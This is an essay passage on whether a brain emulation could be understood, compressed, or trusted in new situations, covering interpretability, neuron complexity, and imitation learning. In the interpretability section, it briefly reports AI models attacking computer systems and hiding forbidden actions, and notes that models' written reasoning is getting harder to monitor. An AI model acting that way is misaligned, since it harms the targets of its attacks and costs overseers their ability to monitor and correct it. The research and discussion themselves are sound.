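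The psychologist Tal Yarkoni doubts that some parts of the brain have the kind of explanation people want. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, he discussed the default mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people are left to their own thoughts. Researchers have linked it to memories of one's own life, thinking about other people and daydreaming. Yarkoni thinks the network has no core function, though many researchers want to find one. He sees it as a useful summary of many separate mechanisms, and thinks a true account of them might be too complicated to feel like understanding. If he is right, researchers with complete access to an emulation could describe all of the mechanisms and still have no simple explanation of what the network does.

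Byrnes is more hopeful about particular circuits. He thinks a few thousand distinct groups of neurons produce people's innate drives, such as the response to loneliness, and that specialists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. He also expects that, if uploading ever happens, it will come through reverse engineering, so its makers would already be able to explain many circuits by the time they finished.

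### What people can explain in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are a better comparison than the chip because they learn their abilities and nobody designs their circuits. *The Story So Far*, an introduction to interpretability research, describes language models as "grown, not built". Anyone who has a model's files can read all its connections and watch every artificial neuron while the model answers a question.

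People used to find most of those neurons baffling. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not guess what it did. Another project that year explained about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Many researchers blamed superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have too few to give each concept its own.

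Nick Cammarata, who started the second project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary checks of the mid-sized language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one job that expanded. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, but the improvement since 2023 is too large for that to explain all of it.

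Such labels are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activated them and what they added to a model's output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activity steered the models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that most techniques they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

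But knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to explain how the model reasons. One strict test of a description is to replace part of the model with it and see how well the model still works. In 2024, many researchers described models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting the best of these descriptions at a single layer reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Methods have improved since, but a correct label for a neuron would not by itself pass this test.

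Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or catching misbehaviour that never appears in its written reasoning.

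This is weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons were largely about urgency. AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people needed answers quickly. But full access, years of work and the resources of a leading AI company had not yet produced a full explanation.

### Which methods would carry over

Some of these methods would work on an emulated brain with few changes, while others depend on features that brains lack.

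| Method | What it needs | In an emulated brain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or silencing neurons | Control over their activity | Works directly |
| Labelling neurons by what activates them | Many varied inputs | Works, but slowly, and labels may go out of date |
| Tracing influence with gradients | Outputs that change smoothly | Needs an approximation for spikes |
| Watching structure form during training | A record of the training | Nobody has recorded the original person's development |
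| Reading written reasoning | A system that reasons in text | Works only when the emulation thinks aloud or takes notes |

Labelling neurons would be expensive. If an emulated person read a million short passages for ten seconds each while researchers recorded every neuron, the process would take about 2,800 hours and cost about $110 million at $40,000 an hour. Researchers would have to reset the emulation after each passage, or earlier passages would affect its responses to later ones.

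Gradients cause a different problem. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which concepts a language model is representing partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of the derivatives ∂y_i/∂x_j, which measure how much each later value y_i would change if an earlier value x_j changed slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in a text to get one linear map per layer, which turns the layer's activity into a list of words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

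A simple spiking neuron fires only when its voltage reaches a threshold, so the derivative of its output with respect to voltage is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Researchers who train spiking networks replace this jump with a smooth curve, and the same method might work on an emulation. They would still need substitutes for a language model's orderly layers and fixed vocabulary, because signals in a brain constantly loop back and most neurons are not involved in choosing words.

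Plasticity would make an emulation even harder to interpret. A language model's connections stay the same while people use it, so a neuron that detects Paris continues to do so. In an emulation that learns, the synapses change with every experience, and neuromodulators can alter how a circuit responds within seconds. Researchers could freeze the synapses to study the emulation at one moment, but then they could not see how it learns, which they also need to explain.

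Language models have another advantage in that they often write out their reasoning before answering. Reading that reasoning has been among the easiest ways to monitor them, though Lindsey reported that it is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing out the steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

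Researchers could ask an emulated person to think aloud, but people are unaware of much of what their brains do. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of reading a sentence while circuits in the brain adjust the reader's posture and turn lines and curves into words. The reader can describe a deliberate plan or a mental image but not this automatic processing. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Researchers could try to train a similar translator for an emulation, using the person's reports as examples, but they would have little to check it against when it described processes the person could not report.

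### The experiments that only an emulation allows

An emulation would still be far easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could save its state, run it on a problem, then restore the saved state and run it again with one neuron silenced. If they also repeated every input and random number, any difference between the runs would have to come from silencing that neuron. They could also disconnect a region and feed it signals of their choice, which would separate one computation from the rest much as Jonas and Kording wanted. Afterwards, they could undo the damage by loading the saved copy. Researchers cannot silence whichever neuron they choose in a living person, let alone return the whole brain to an earlier state.

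Exact repetition would also solve the storage problem. A full snapshot of an emulation that can learn takes up about 5 petabytes, so saving one every second for an hour would require 18 exabytes. But researchers could save a single snapshot and the inputs that followed, then rerun the hour whenever they wanted to look at another part of the brain.

Even small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, so removing one spike from an emulation might eventually change the timing of spikes all over the brain. Researchers would know for certain that removing the spike caused these changes, but they would learn very little about what the spike was for. To find effects that matter, they would have to repeat each experiment with different random numbers and average the results, much as they average repeated trials in animals.

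Researchers would also have to choose which experiments to run. At $40,000 an hour, a one-minute test costs about $670, so silencing each of the brain's 86 billion neurons in turn would cost about $57 trillion. Silencing 3,000 groups of neurons in turn would cost only $2 million. But many circuits can compensate for one another, so researchers might see an effect only when they silenced several at once. Testing every pair of groups would cost about $3 billion, and every set of three about $3 trillion. Each test would cover only a minute of behaviour in one situation.

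The experimental advantages of an emulation make explanation much more feasible, but they would not be enough without good hypotheses to test. The best evidence is artificial neural networks. Researchers have been able to pause, copy, alter and rerun these networks for years, at far lower cost than an emulation, and can also compute their gradients. They have explained many individual neurons and some unwanted behaviours this way, but the leading models are still largely unexplained as wholes.

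AI could speed up this work. Cammarata wants AI agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits on a huge scale, and similar agents could run experiments on an emulation continuously. They might produce a correct account of millions of circuits that no single person could absorb, as Yarkoni expects will happen in neuroscience generally. People could look up what a given circuit does or why the emulation misheard a word. But to predict how the emulation would behave after a year in a difficult job, they would have to combine thousands of those entries, and they might find it easier to just run it.

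## Why an emulation would not be a compact program

An emulation would be easier to explain if a much shorter program could reproduce its behavior. But an emulation built from a scan would consist mainly of petabytes of numbers, and nobody knows how far they could be compressed before the program stopped behaving like the person scanned.

### Measuring the shortest description

The description length of a piece of data, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If U(p) is the output of program p in a fixed programming language, and |p| is the program's length in bits, then the description length of x is

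K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A one-line loop can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Any program that prints x puts an upper limit on K(x), but no general method can find the exact value. Suppose a program could calculate K(x) for any x. A second program could contain it, check every string in order, and print the first string whose K(x) is over a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So the first program cannot exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that, beyond a certain length,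 nobody can even prove that a particular string has no shorter description.

So nobody will ever prove that an emulation has no compact equivalent. People can only judge whether one exists from the programs they know how to write and from what a brain seems to contain.

The length of the shortest program also depends on how closely it has to match the brain. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) compares a neuron to a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. At a coarse scale a neuron looks like a simple switch, but at a finer scale its branches do calculations of their own. An emulation has to match behaviour only to within the brain's own noise, so its shortest program could be much shorter than an exact record of the brain's synapses.

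### A genome and a brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 775 megabytes. Djbinder puts the synaptic state of an emulation at 3 to 5 petabytes, about four to six million times the size of the genome.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made a similar comparison using only the wiring. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He concluded that the genome is at least a million times too small to hold the list. His figures give a factor of about 600,000, but more recent counts of neurons and synapses raise it to almost exactly a million.

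| Description | Size | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 775 megabytes | 1 |
| Synaptic state after deleting 90% of a 3.5-petabyte total | 350 terabytes | 450,000 times |
| List of which neurons connect (86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses) | 770 terabytes | 1 million times |
| Full synaptic state | 3 to 5 petabytes | 4 to 6 million times |

Part of the difference comes from learning, since a person's vocabulary, skills and memories are not in their genes. Chance also contributes, because a genetic wiring rule such as "connect to about a tenth of the nearby cells" doesn't specify which cells. The *C. elegans* genome is large enough to list the worm's wiring over 2,000 times, yet many connections still differ between individual worms. Some of the remaining data probably makes no difference to thought. For example, synapses are noisy, so a brain is unlikely to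 depend on their exact strengths.

A shorter program could leave out irrelevant detail. It could also replace the wiring that formed by chance during development with new random wiring, if any brain built by the same rules would be acceptable. But it would have to keep what the person had learned, and learning adjusts the connections that happened to form. A memory stored in one person's wiring would be meaningless in another's, so the program might have to keep much of the chance wiring too.

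*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal for building emulations out of artificial neural networks, gives a very optimistic estimate of how much of an emulation would be specific to one person. People have almost identical genes and learn about the same world, so a general model trained on many brains might supply nearly everything, with each individual adding only "a few megabytes of personal history". Three megabytes over 30 years is about one bit every 40 seconds, which seems very low for everything a person learns, and the proposal offers no measurements to support the estimate. The general model would also be enormous, and understanding the emulation would require understanding that model too.

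The genome doesn't cap the description of a person at 775 megabytes, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and the cell needs a womb, then a body, and then decades of experience. A program that grew a brain from a genome would have to include all of these. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, how development turns a genome into working circuits is a mystery, so nobody could write such a program today. If someone did, it would produce a different person, just as identical twins are different people despite sharing a genome.

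### The genomic bottleneck

The genome cannot describe an adult brain, but it contains enough information to start a brain that develops into one. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck". The instructions that evolved for building brains had to fit into a small set of rules, and he argues that much of what animals can do comes from these rules. For example, a colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug.

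Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how well a small set of rules can specify a working network. They gave every artificial neuron a short binary label and trained a small "genomic" network to take the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. It could then generate all the weights of a much larger network. The team alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce its weights. They wanted to minimise

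J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀(G) is the large network's error before it has any further training, H(G) is the size of the small network, and γ sets how much size matters.

The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a version of it that was 94% accurate from the start, and one with 613 parameters generated a version that was 79% accurate. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to that of the trained network even after 3,500-fold compression. The method did worse on small colour photographs, where 92-fold compression reduced accuracy from 89% to 76%.

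These results show that a skilled network can have a short description, but they don't show that an emulation has one. The tasks were narrow, and even the best compression ratio was over a thousand times smaller than the ratio of the information in a brain's synapses to that in its genome. The team also kept retraining the large network until it became compressible. Researchers who emulate a person cannot do this, because they have to match a brain that has already grown.

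Compression also removed quirks. A simulated cheetah usually learned odd ways of moving forward, such as sliding on its back, but after 4.9-fold compression it learned only to run normally. This is an improvement for a robot, but an emulation of a particular person is supposed to preserve many of that person's quirks.

Byrnes also distinguishes the method by which a brain learns from the contents of an adult brain. In his view, the neocortex is a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and to choose actions that bring rewards. Its learning method could be short enough for people to understand and program, even though an adult's knowledge is vast. He thinks the biology can be very complicated even where its purpose is simple. For example, biologists have struggled for decades to explain how a few neurons in a crab's stomach produce a rhythm, but a programmer can produce one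 with a single line of code. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where evolution may have added thousands of separate instincts with no common principle.

Zador puts more weight than Byrnes on innate circuits and less on a general learning method. But both views imply that the design of a learning system as capable as a human brain could be far smaller than an emulation. People who wanted a compact AGI would therefore look for that design and let the system learn. An emulation would give them a copy of one adult brain that had already learned, and they would still have to work out the design from it.

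### How complicated is one neuron?

If each neuron were complicated, even the design might be long. To measure a neuron's complexity, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020). The networks received the same incoming spikes as the simulated neuron and had to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire.

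A network with a single hidden unit copied a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron almost perfectly, but the detailed neuron model needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That larger network had an AUC of 0.991, meaning that when given two random milliseconds, one with a spike and one without, it rated the one with the spike as more likely to contain one 99.1% of the time. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when nearby synapses are also active, so each stretch of dendrite responds to combinations of inputs. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) gave the range as five to eight layers, and *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, put the total at 600 to 900 artificial neurons.

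But those numbers are upper limits. The seven-layer network had about 10 million parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that matched the same simulated neuron about as well with 53,000. The model has a small set of internal variables that fade at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each branch needed only 8,000 parameters.

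The estimated size of an emulation depends heavily on how many parameters each neuron needs. With 10 million two-byte parameters for each of 86 billion neurons, a brain would take up 1.7 exabytes, about 500 times more than djbinder's estimate for synaptic state. With 8,000 parameters per neuron, it would take up 1.4 petabytes. Neurons of the same type could probably share many of these parameters, which would reduce the total further.

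Human neurons are harder to copy than rat neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained a three-layer network to imitate each of 12 human and 12 rat neuron models and scored the neurons by how badly the network did:

complexity = ½ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)).

The human neurons scored 0.38 on average and the rat neurons 0.22. These scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network's error was roughly twice as large for the human cells. Total dendrite surface area was the best single predictor of a cell's score. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared one cell from each species and found the human one harder to copy at every network depth tested.

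All of this work uses simulated neurons. Dolan (2026) pointed out in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* that the human models leave out some ion channels because nobody has measured them well enough, and that a different artificial network could give different scores.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) examines whether the complexity that makes a neuron hard to imitate also helps it compute, by training the synapses of a simulated rat neuron to perform tasks. The neuron learned to classify images and sounds far better than an integrate-and-fire neuron could. It also learned to tell whether an odd or even number of its ten inputs were on, which normally takes a network with several layers. An algorithm tuned the synapses for these tasks, and it is still unknown whether neurons in a living brain do anything similar.

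Together these studies make it hard to defend an emulation built from the simplest point neurons. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a brain has a fairly short design, because a design can describe each type of neuron once and reuse that description billions of times.

### Distilling an emulation

Researchers might distill a finished emulation into a smaller model. They could run the emulation, record every spike entering and leaving one brain region, and train a small network to predict the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones. They could then do the same for other regions and join the networks. If they recorded only behavior, such as speech and movement, as in the "lo-fi" proposal for mice, they would need many more hours of data.

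A few seconds of behaviour would be much easier to distil than a few years. With the computing time needed to emulate one year, researchers could produce about three million ten-second examples, starting them from saved states and running them on many computers at once. The same computing time would produce only one example of how the person changes over a year. At $40,000 an hour, it would cost about $350 million, and even at five times human speed it would take ten weeks.

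Small errors would also add up. A distilled model that went wrong in one ten-second clip out of 100,000 would do extremely well in short tests, but it would go wrong about 30 times a year. Most of these errors might not matter, since people recover from many of their mistakes. Errors that affected learning would be more dangerous, because they would carry over into everything the model did later. Djbinder guesses that distilling the next few seconds of someone's behaviour would be feasible, but is much less confident about distilling how their beliefs and memories develop over months.

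An emulation may need far more computation than is necessary to match the brain's abilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Djbinder's central estimate for an emulation is 600 times higher, at 6 × 10¹⁷, and a simulation that updated every synapse at every step would need over 10,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

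Carlsmith's estimate is of the computing power needed to match a person's abilities, though, and a program could match them without having that person's memories or character. The estimate is also of speed, not program length. A program can be long and fast, like a large table of stored answers, or short and slow, like a simulation of an embryo. So 10¹⁵ operations per second is good evidence that emulation wastes computing power, but weak evidence that a short program could replace a particular person.

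### What a shorter program would allow

One person can completely check a program of a few thousand lines. Reading 775 megabytes at 25 characters a second without stopping would take about a year, and reading 3.5 petabytes would take 4.4 million years.

Short programs are also easier to prove things about. A proof that a system never does something has to cover every state it could reach, and a system with n on-off parts has up to 2ⁿ states. In a compact program, a few rules may govern huge numbers of these states. Programmers can find the rule responsible for a behaviour and change it, whereas one habit in an emulation might depend on millions of synapses that also do other jobs.

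A compact emulation could still be hard to understand, especially if distillation produced it by packing many functions into the same few parameters. Biologists have the complete human genome, which is short compared with an emulation, and they still cannot read a brain's design from it.

Large language models are not compact either, which is a reasonable objection to treating size as a special weakness of emulation. If a leading model runs on 8 to 16 H100 chips, as djbinder assumes, it takes up at most 1.3 terabytes, about 2,700 times less than a 3.5-petabyte emulation. Even 1.3 terabytes is far too much for anyone to read or prove much about.

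The more important difference is that a language model's makers have everything that was used to produce it. They wrote a fairly short training program, chose the text and can store the few numbers that set the random choices. Together these describe the model completely, though the text makes the description long, and the makers can change any of them and train the model again. An emulation's makers would have only the finished brain, because nobody recorded the experiences and accidents that produced it.

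## What can be known about an emulation's behaviour in new situations

Nobody could read through an emulation of several petabytes or prove much about it, so its makers would have to judge it mainly by testing it and comparing it with recordings. Tests and recordings cover only the contexts that were observed, so the makers would have to infer what the emulation would do in any other. Two models that match every recording can still act very differently in a situation nobody recorded.

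### When several models fit the same data

Suppose a model has adjustable settings θ, such as its synapse strengths, and produces the output M(θ, c) in context c. Researchers have recorded the real brain's output y(c) in a set of contexts D. The settings that fit the recordings to within a tolerance ε form the set

Θ(D) = { θ : |M(θ, c) − y(c)| ≤ ε for every c in D }.

In a new context c′, the recordings leave an uncertainty as large as the biggest disagreement between any two settings θ₁ and θ₂ in that set:

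spread(c′) = max |M(θ₁, c′) − M(θ₂, c′)|.

The data underdetermine a model if different parameter settings fit the data but predict different behaviour in new situations. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is r = w_A·A + w_B·B, where A and B are the firing rates of two cells that connect to it. In every recording, the two cells and the neuron all fire at the same rate. The recordings therefore show that w_A + w_B = 1, but they don't determine either weight.

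| w_A and w_B | Prediction when A and B both fire 10 times a second | Prediction when only A fires 10 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 and −2 | 10 | 30 |

Another thousand hours of the same kind of recording would not help, because A and B would still fire together, but an experiment that silenced B would settle the question. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to interfere with chosen neurons as well as record them.

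Some underdetermination is harmless. If a signal x passes through two synapses in a row, with strengths u and v, the output is u·v·x. Strengths of 2 and 3 give the same output as strengths of 1 and 6 for every input, so it doesn't matter which pair a model uses unless something changes one of the synapses. Adding 1 to u, for example, gives 9x with the first pair and 12x with the second.

*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2018) explains that many models in biology are "sloppy", meaning that their behaviour depends on only a few combinations of their parameters. Researchers might be able to learn those few combinations from limited data and ignore the rest. But a combination that makes no difference in the recorded situations could make a large difference in new ones.

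### Lobster circuits with the same rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how many different combinations of neuron and synapse properties could produce the activity recorded from a real circuit. The circuit is a small group of neurons that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. Its three kinds of neuron fire in turn, in a cycle of about 1.5 seconds. The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, gave each neuron five or six versions and each synapse five or six strengths, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

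The neurons fired in the right order in 20% of these circuits. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters, and kept only the 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) that fell within the normal range on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Two of these circuits produced very similar rhythms even though the conductances the team compared all differed by at least a factor of three.

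Requiring a closer match didn't narrow the possibilities much. The team found hundreds of circuits within 10% of a chosen circuit on all 15 measures, and most of their synapses still ranged from absent to as strong as the model allowed. The recordings did constrain one synapse, which was weak in 99.9% of the circuits that passed and is also weak in real lobsters.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether such a database of models can show that real animals vary this much. The question is important to biologists, but even if every lobster had identical settings, the makers of an emulation could not work them out from the rhythm alone.

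Testing the possible circuits in more conditions would probably narrow the set. Neuromodulators make the real circuit produce several other rhythms, and Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring the models to work under these chemicals too could rule out some of the models. If so, some circuits that look interchangeable in normal conditions must behave differently when the chemistry changes.

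Newer studies have found that other models can also behave alike despite large internal differences. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), simulated stomach circuits had closely matched timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) describes models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that helps keep similar memories apart. Four of the networks had similar activity and performed this function about equally well, but their connections differed greatly, and in one network one type of cell never fired.

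In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks. As the tasks became more complex, the networks' activity became more alike, but their connection strengths became less alike. Rich data about a person might therefore produce models whose neurons behave alike now but are connected differently, which could matter later if the connections changed.

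### Copying from behaviour

Underdetermination is worst for a copy made only from behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

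A person who wrote 1,000 words a day in a diary for 50 years would produce about 110 megabytes of text, roughly 30 million times less than a 3.5-petabyte emulation. Much of the emulation's data may be irrelevant to behaviour, but the diary would lack any childhood memory that the person never wrote about.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because people also misremember and invent details, and a faithful emulation would too. But its inventions would have the same causes as the person's, so they would tend to be the ones that person would have made.

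Small errors can also grow when a model copies a person's actions one step at a time. Suppose that in situations like those in its training data, the model makes a wrong choice with probability ε = 0.0001 per step, and that it runs for T = 100 steps. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

εT = 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

A mistake may instead lead to a situation that the person never got into, so that the training data contain no example of how to get out of it. In the worst case, every later step is wrong as well. A mistake on the first step then spoils 100 steps, a mistake on the second spoils 99, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

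ε(100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 0.5.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard result in 2010, using the simpler bound εT², which equals 1 here. The same error rate can therefore produce between 0.01 and 1 wrong steps in 100 on average, depending on how well the model recovers. The upper bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so errors can soon become a serious problem in longer runs. Over 10,000 steps, the model has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and in the worst case about 37% of its steps would be wrong on average.

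Most of life is more forgiving than this, and a model that has seen people correct their mistakes may learn to do so too. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon also proposed a remedy in 2011, in which researchers let the imitator act, ask the person what they would have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. With this method, the total error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if mistakes are recoverable. But it works only while the person is available to answer.

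### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda went further in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved a guarantee for an imitator that cannot start again after a mistake. Their imitator considers many possible models of the person and weights each by how well it has predicted the person's actions so far. At every step it keeps the most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose the action and learns from the choice.

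Suppose two models are still plausible. One gives the person a 70% chance of sending an email and a 30% chance of waiting, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator has a 60% chance of sending the email, a 30% chance of waiting, and a 10% chance of asking.

As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would. If it asks the person with probability q, then any action, whether the imitator or the person takes it, is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the person always chose. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the requests quickly become rare. They also proved an upper limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely under the person. A disaster that the person would almost never have caused therefore stays improbable, even in a situation nobody has seen before.

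An emulation's owners would want this kind of assurance, but it depends on demanding conditions. The candidates must include a correct model of the person from the start. The imitator must also keep track of all the candidates, and no existing computer could do that for a set rich enough to include an accurate model of a human. And the person must be available to take over whenever the imitator requests it, possibly years after training began. A scan that destroys the brain removes the only person who could take over. The guarantee would suit an assistant that learns from a living person much better than an upload.

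### Copying from activity

Some models fitted to recordings of a brain's activity already work outside their training data. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a digital twin of a mouse's visual cortex, built by researchers at Stanford Medicine and their collaborators. They trained it on large sets of recordings from mice watching film clips. It could then predict the neurons' responses to new films and to kinds of display absent from the clips, such as patterns of moving dots.

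This is good evidence that such models can generalise, though the new situations were fairly similar to the training ones. In both training and testing, an awake mouse looked at a screen for a short time. The test did not cover how the same neurons would behave after a month of new experience or under a drug, and the twin did not have to control an animal.

Other tests measure how well a model forecasts neural activity. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on the recording of over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, a model receives a short stretch of activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The training data leave out one kind of visual display, so researchers can check forecasts for a condition the model has never seen. Zanichelli and colleagues report useful forecasts in worms for up to about 20 seconds, but the developers tested those models on the second half of the same recordings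 they had used for training. Zanichelli and colleagues also found that the recordings in every species they reviewed were at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

A model can forecast activity well and still be wrong about its causes. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2026) reports that different densities of ion channels can make a neuron fire in indistinguishable ways, so its spikes alone don't reveal which channels it has. In *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (2025), a model of a small circuit was trained only on the neurons' voltages and predicted them well, but some of the current that should have come through synapses came from the neurons themselves. The model would presumably have underestimated the effect of blocking the synapses.

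Experiments that disturb a network can expose errors of this kind. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis and colleagues built two reference networks with different wiring but similar observable activity. They fitted other networks to that activity and tested how well these predicted the effects of disturbances they had not been trained on. Networks designed to resemble real cortex more closely made better predictions than standard ones, so knowledge of how brains are built can make up for some of what the recordings leave out.

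### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

Stanford University researchers are trying to build a predictive model of the human brain from recordings made without surgery. The Transmitter reported on 2 November 2026 that they plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. They need two methods because a powerful MRI scanner locates brain activity precisely but measures its timing poorly, while a helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*). On 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit participants.

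The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of recording. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory, and describe what they experienced. The team will test its model on conditions left out of the training data and on data from other laboratories, and compare it with simpler models. This is better than testing on more of the same data, but the recordings will still cover a narrow range of situations, since each person will contribute about 140 hours and a 30-year-old has been awake for around 175,000.

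The project also depends on what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls a super-resolution hypothesis. Its researchers propose that a model that has to match both kinds of recording as well as detailed behaviour will capture brain activity more finely than the recordings do, perhaps as finely as electrodes inside the brain would. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and a scanner measures roughly their combined activity. As with neurons A and B, many different patterns could produce the same measurement. Timing, behaviour and a variety of tasks should rule out many of these patterns. Researchers could find out how many by comparing the model with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

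Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that he wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. The model would have to predict the effects of interventions, but the first round of recordings is of people watching, listening and responding. Even accurate predictions might not explain much. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work.

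A model trained on 100 people is also far from a copy of one person. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argued that a true digital twin represents a specific individual and stays connected to the living brain through data. Researchers could correct such a twin whenever the person did something it had failed to predict. The makers of an emulation from a dead brain could compare it with recordings from before the scan, but they could never find out what the original person would have done in a new situation.

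### Copying from structure

A copy of the brain's structure should cope better with new situations, for much the same reason that a calculator can add two numbers nobody has typed into it. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-digit binary numbers, too many to test. But engineers can use 32 small adders to build a circuit that adds any pair. Each small adder has three inputs and therefore only eight possible cases, so someone who has checked those cases and the wiring between the adders can be confident that the circuit will add every pair correctly.

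Neurons are a little like these small adders. When a person visits an unfamiliar city, the scene as a whole is new, but the cells that handle the early stages of vision still receive signals about edges, colours and movement, much as they do at home. Most of the novelty is in how the signals combine. If each model neuron is accurate over its normal range of inputs and the wiring is correct, the emulation should respond as the person would, even to untested combinations. It would also notice and correct mistakes as the person does, so its errors should grow more slowly than in the worst case for an imitator.

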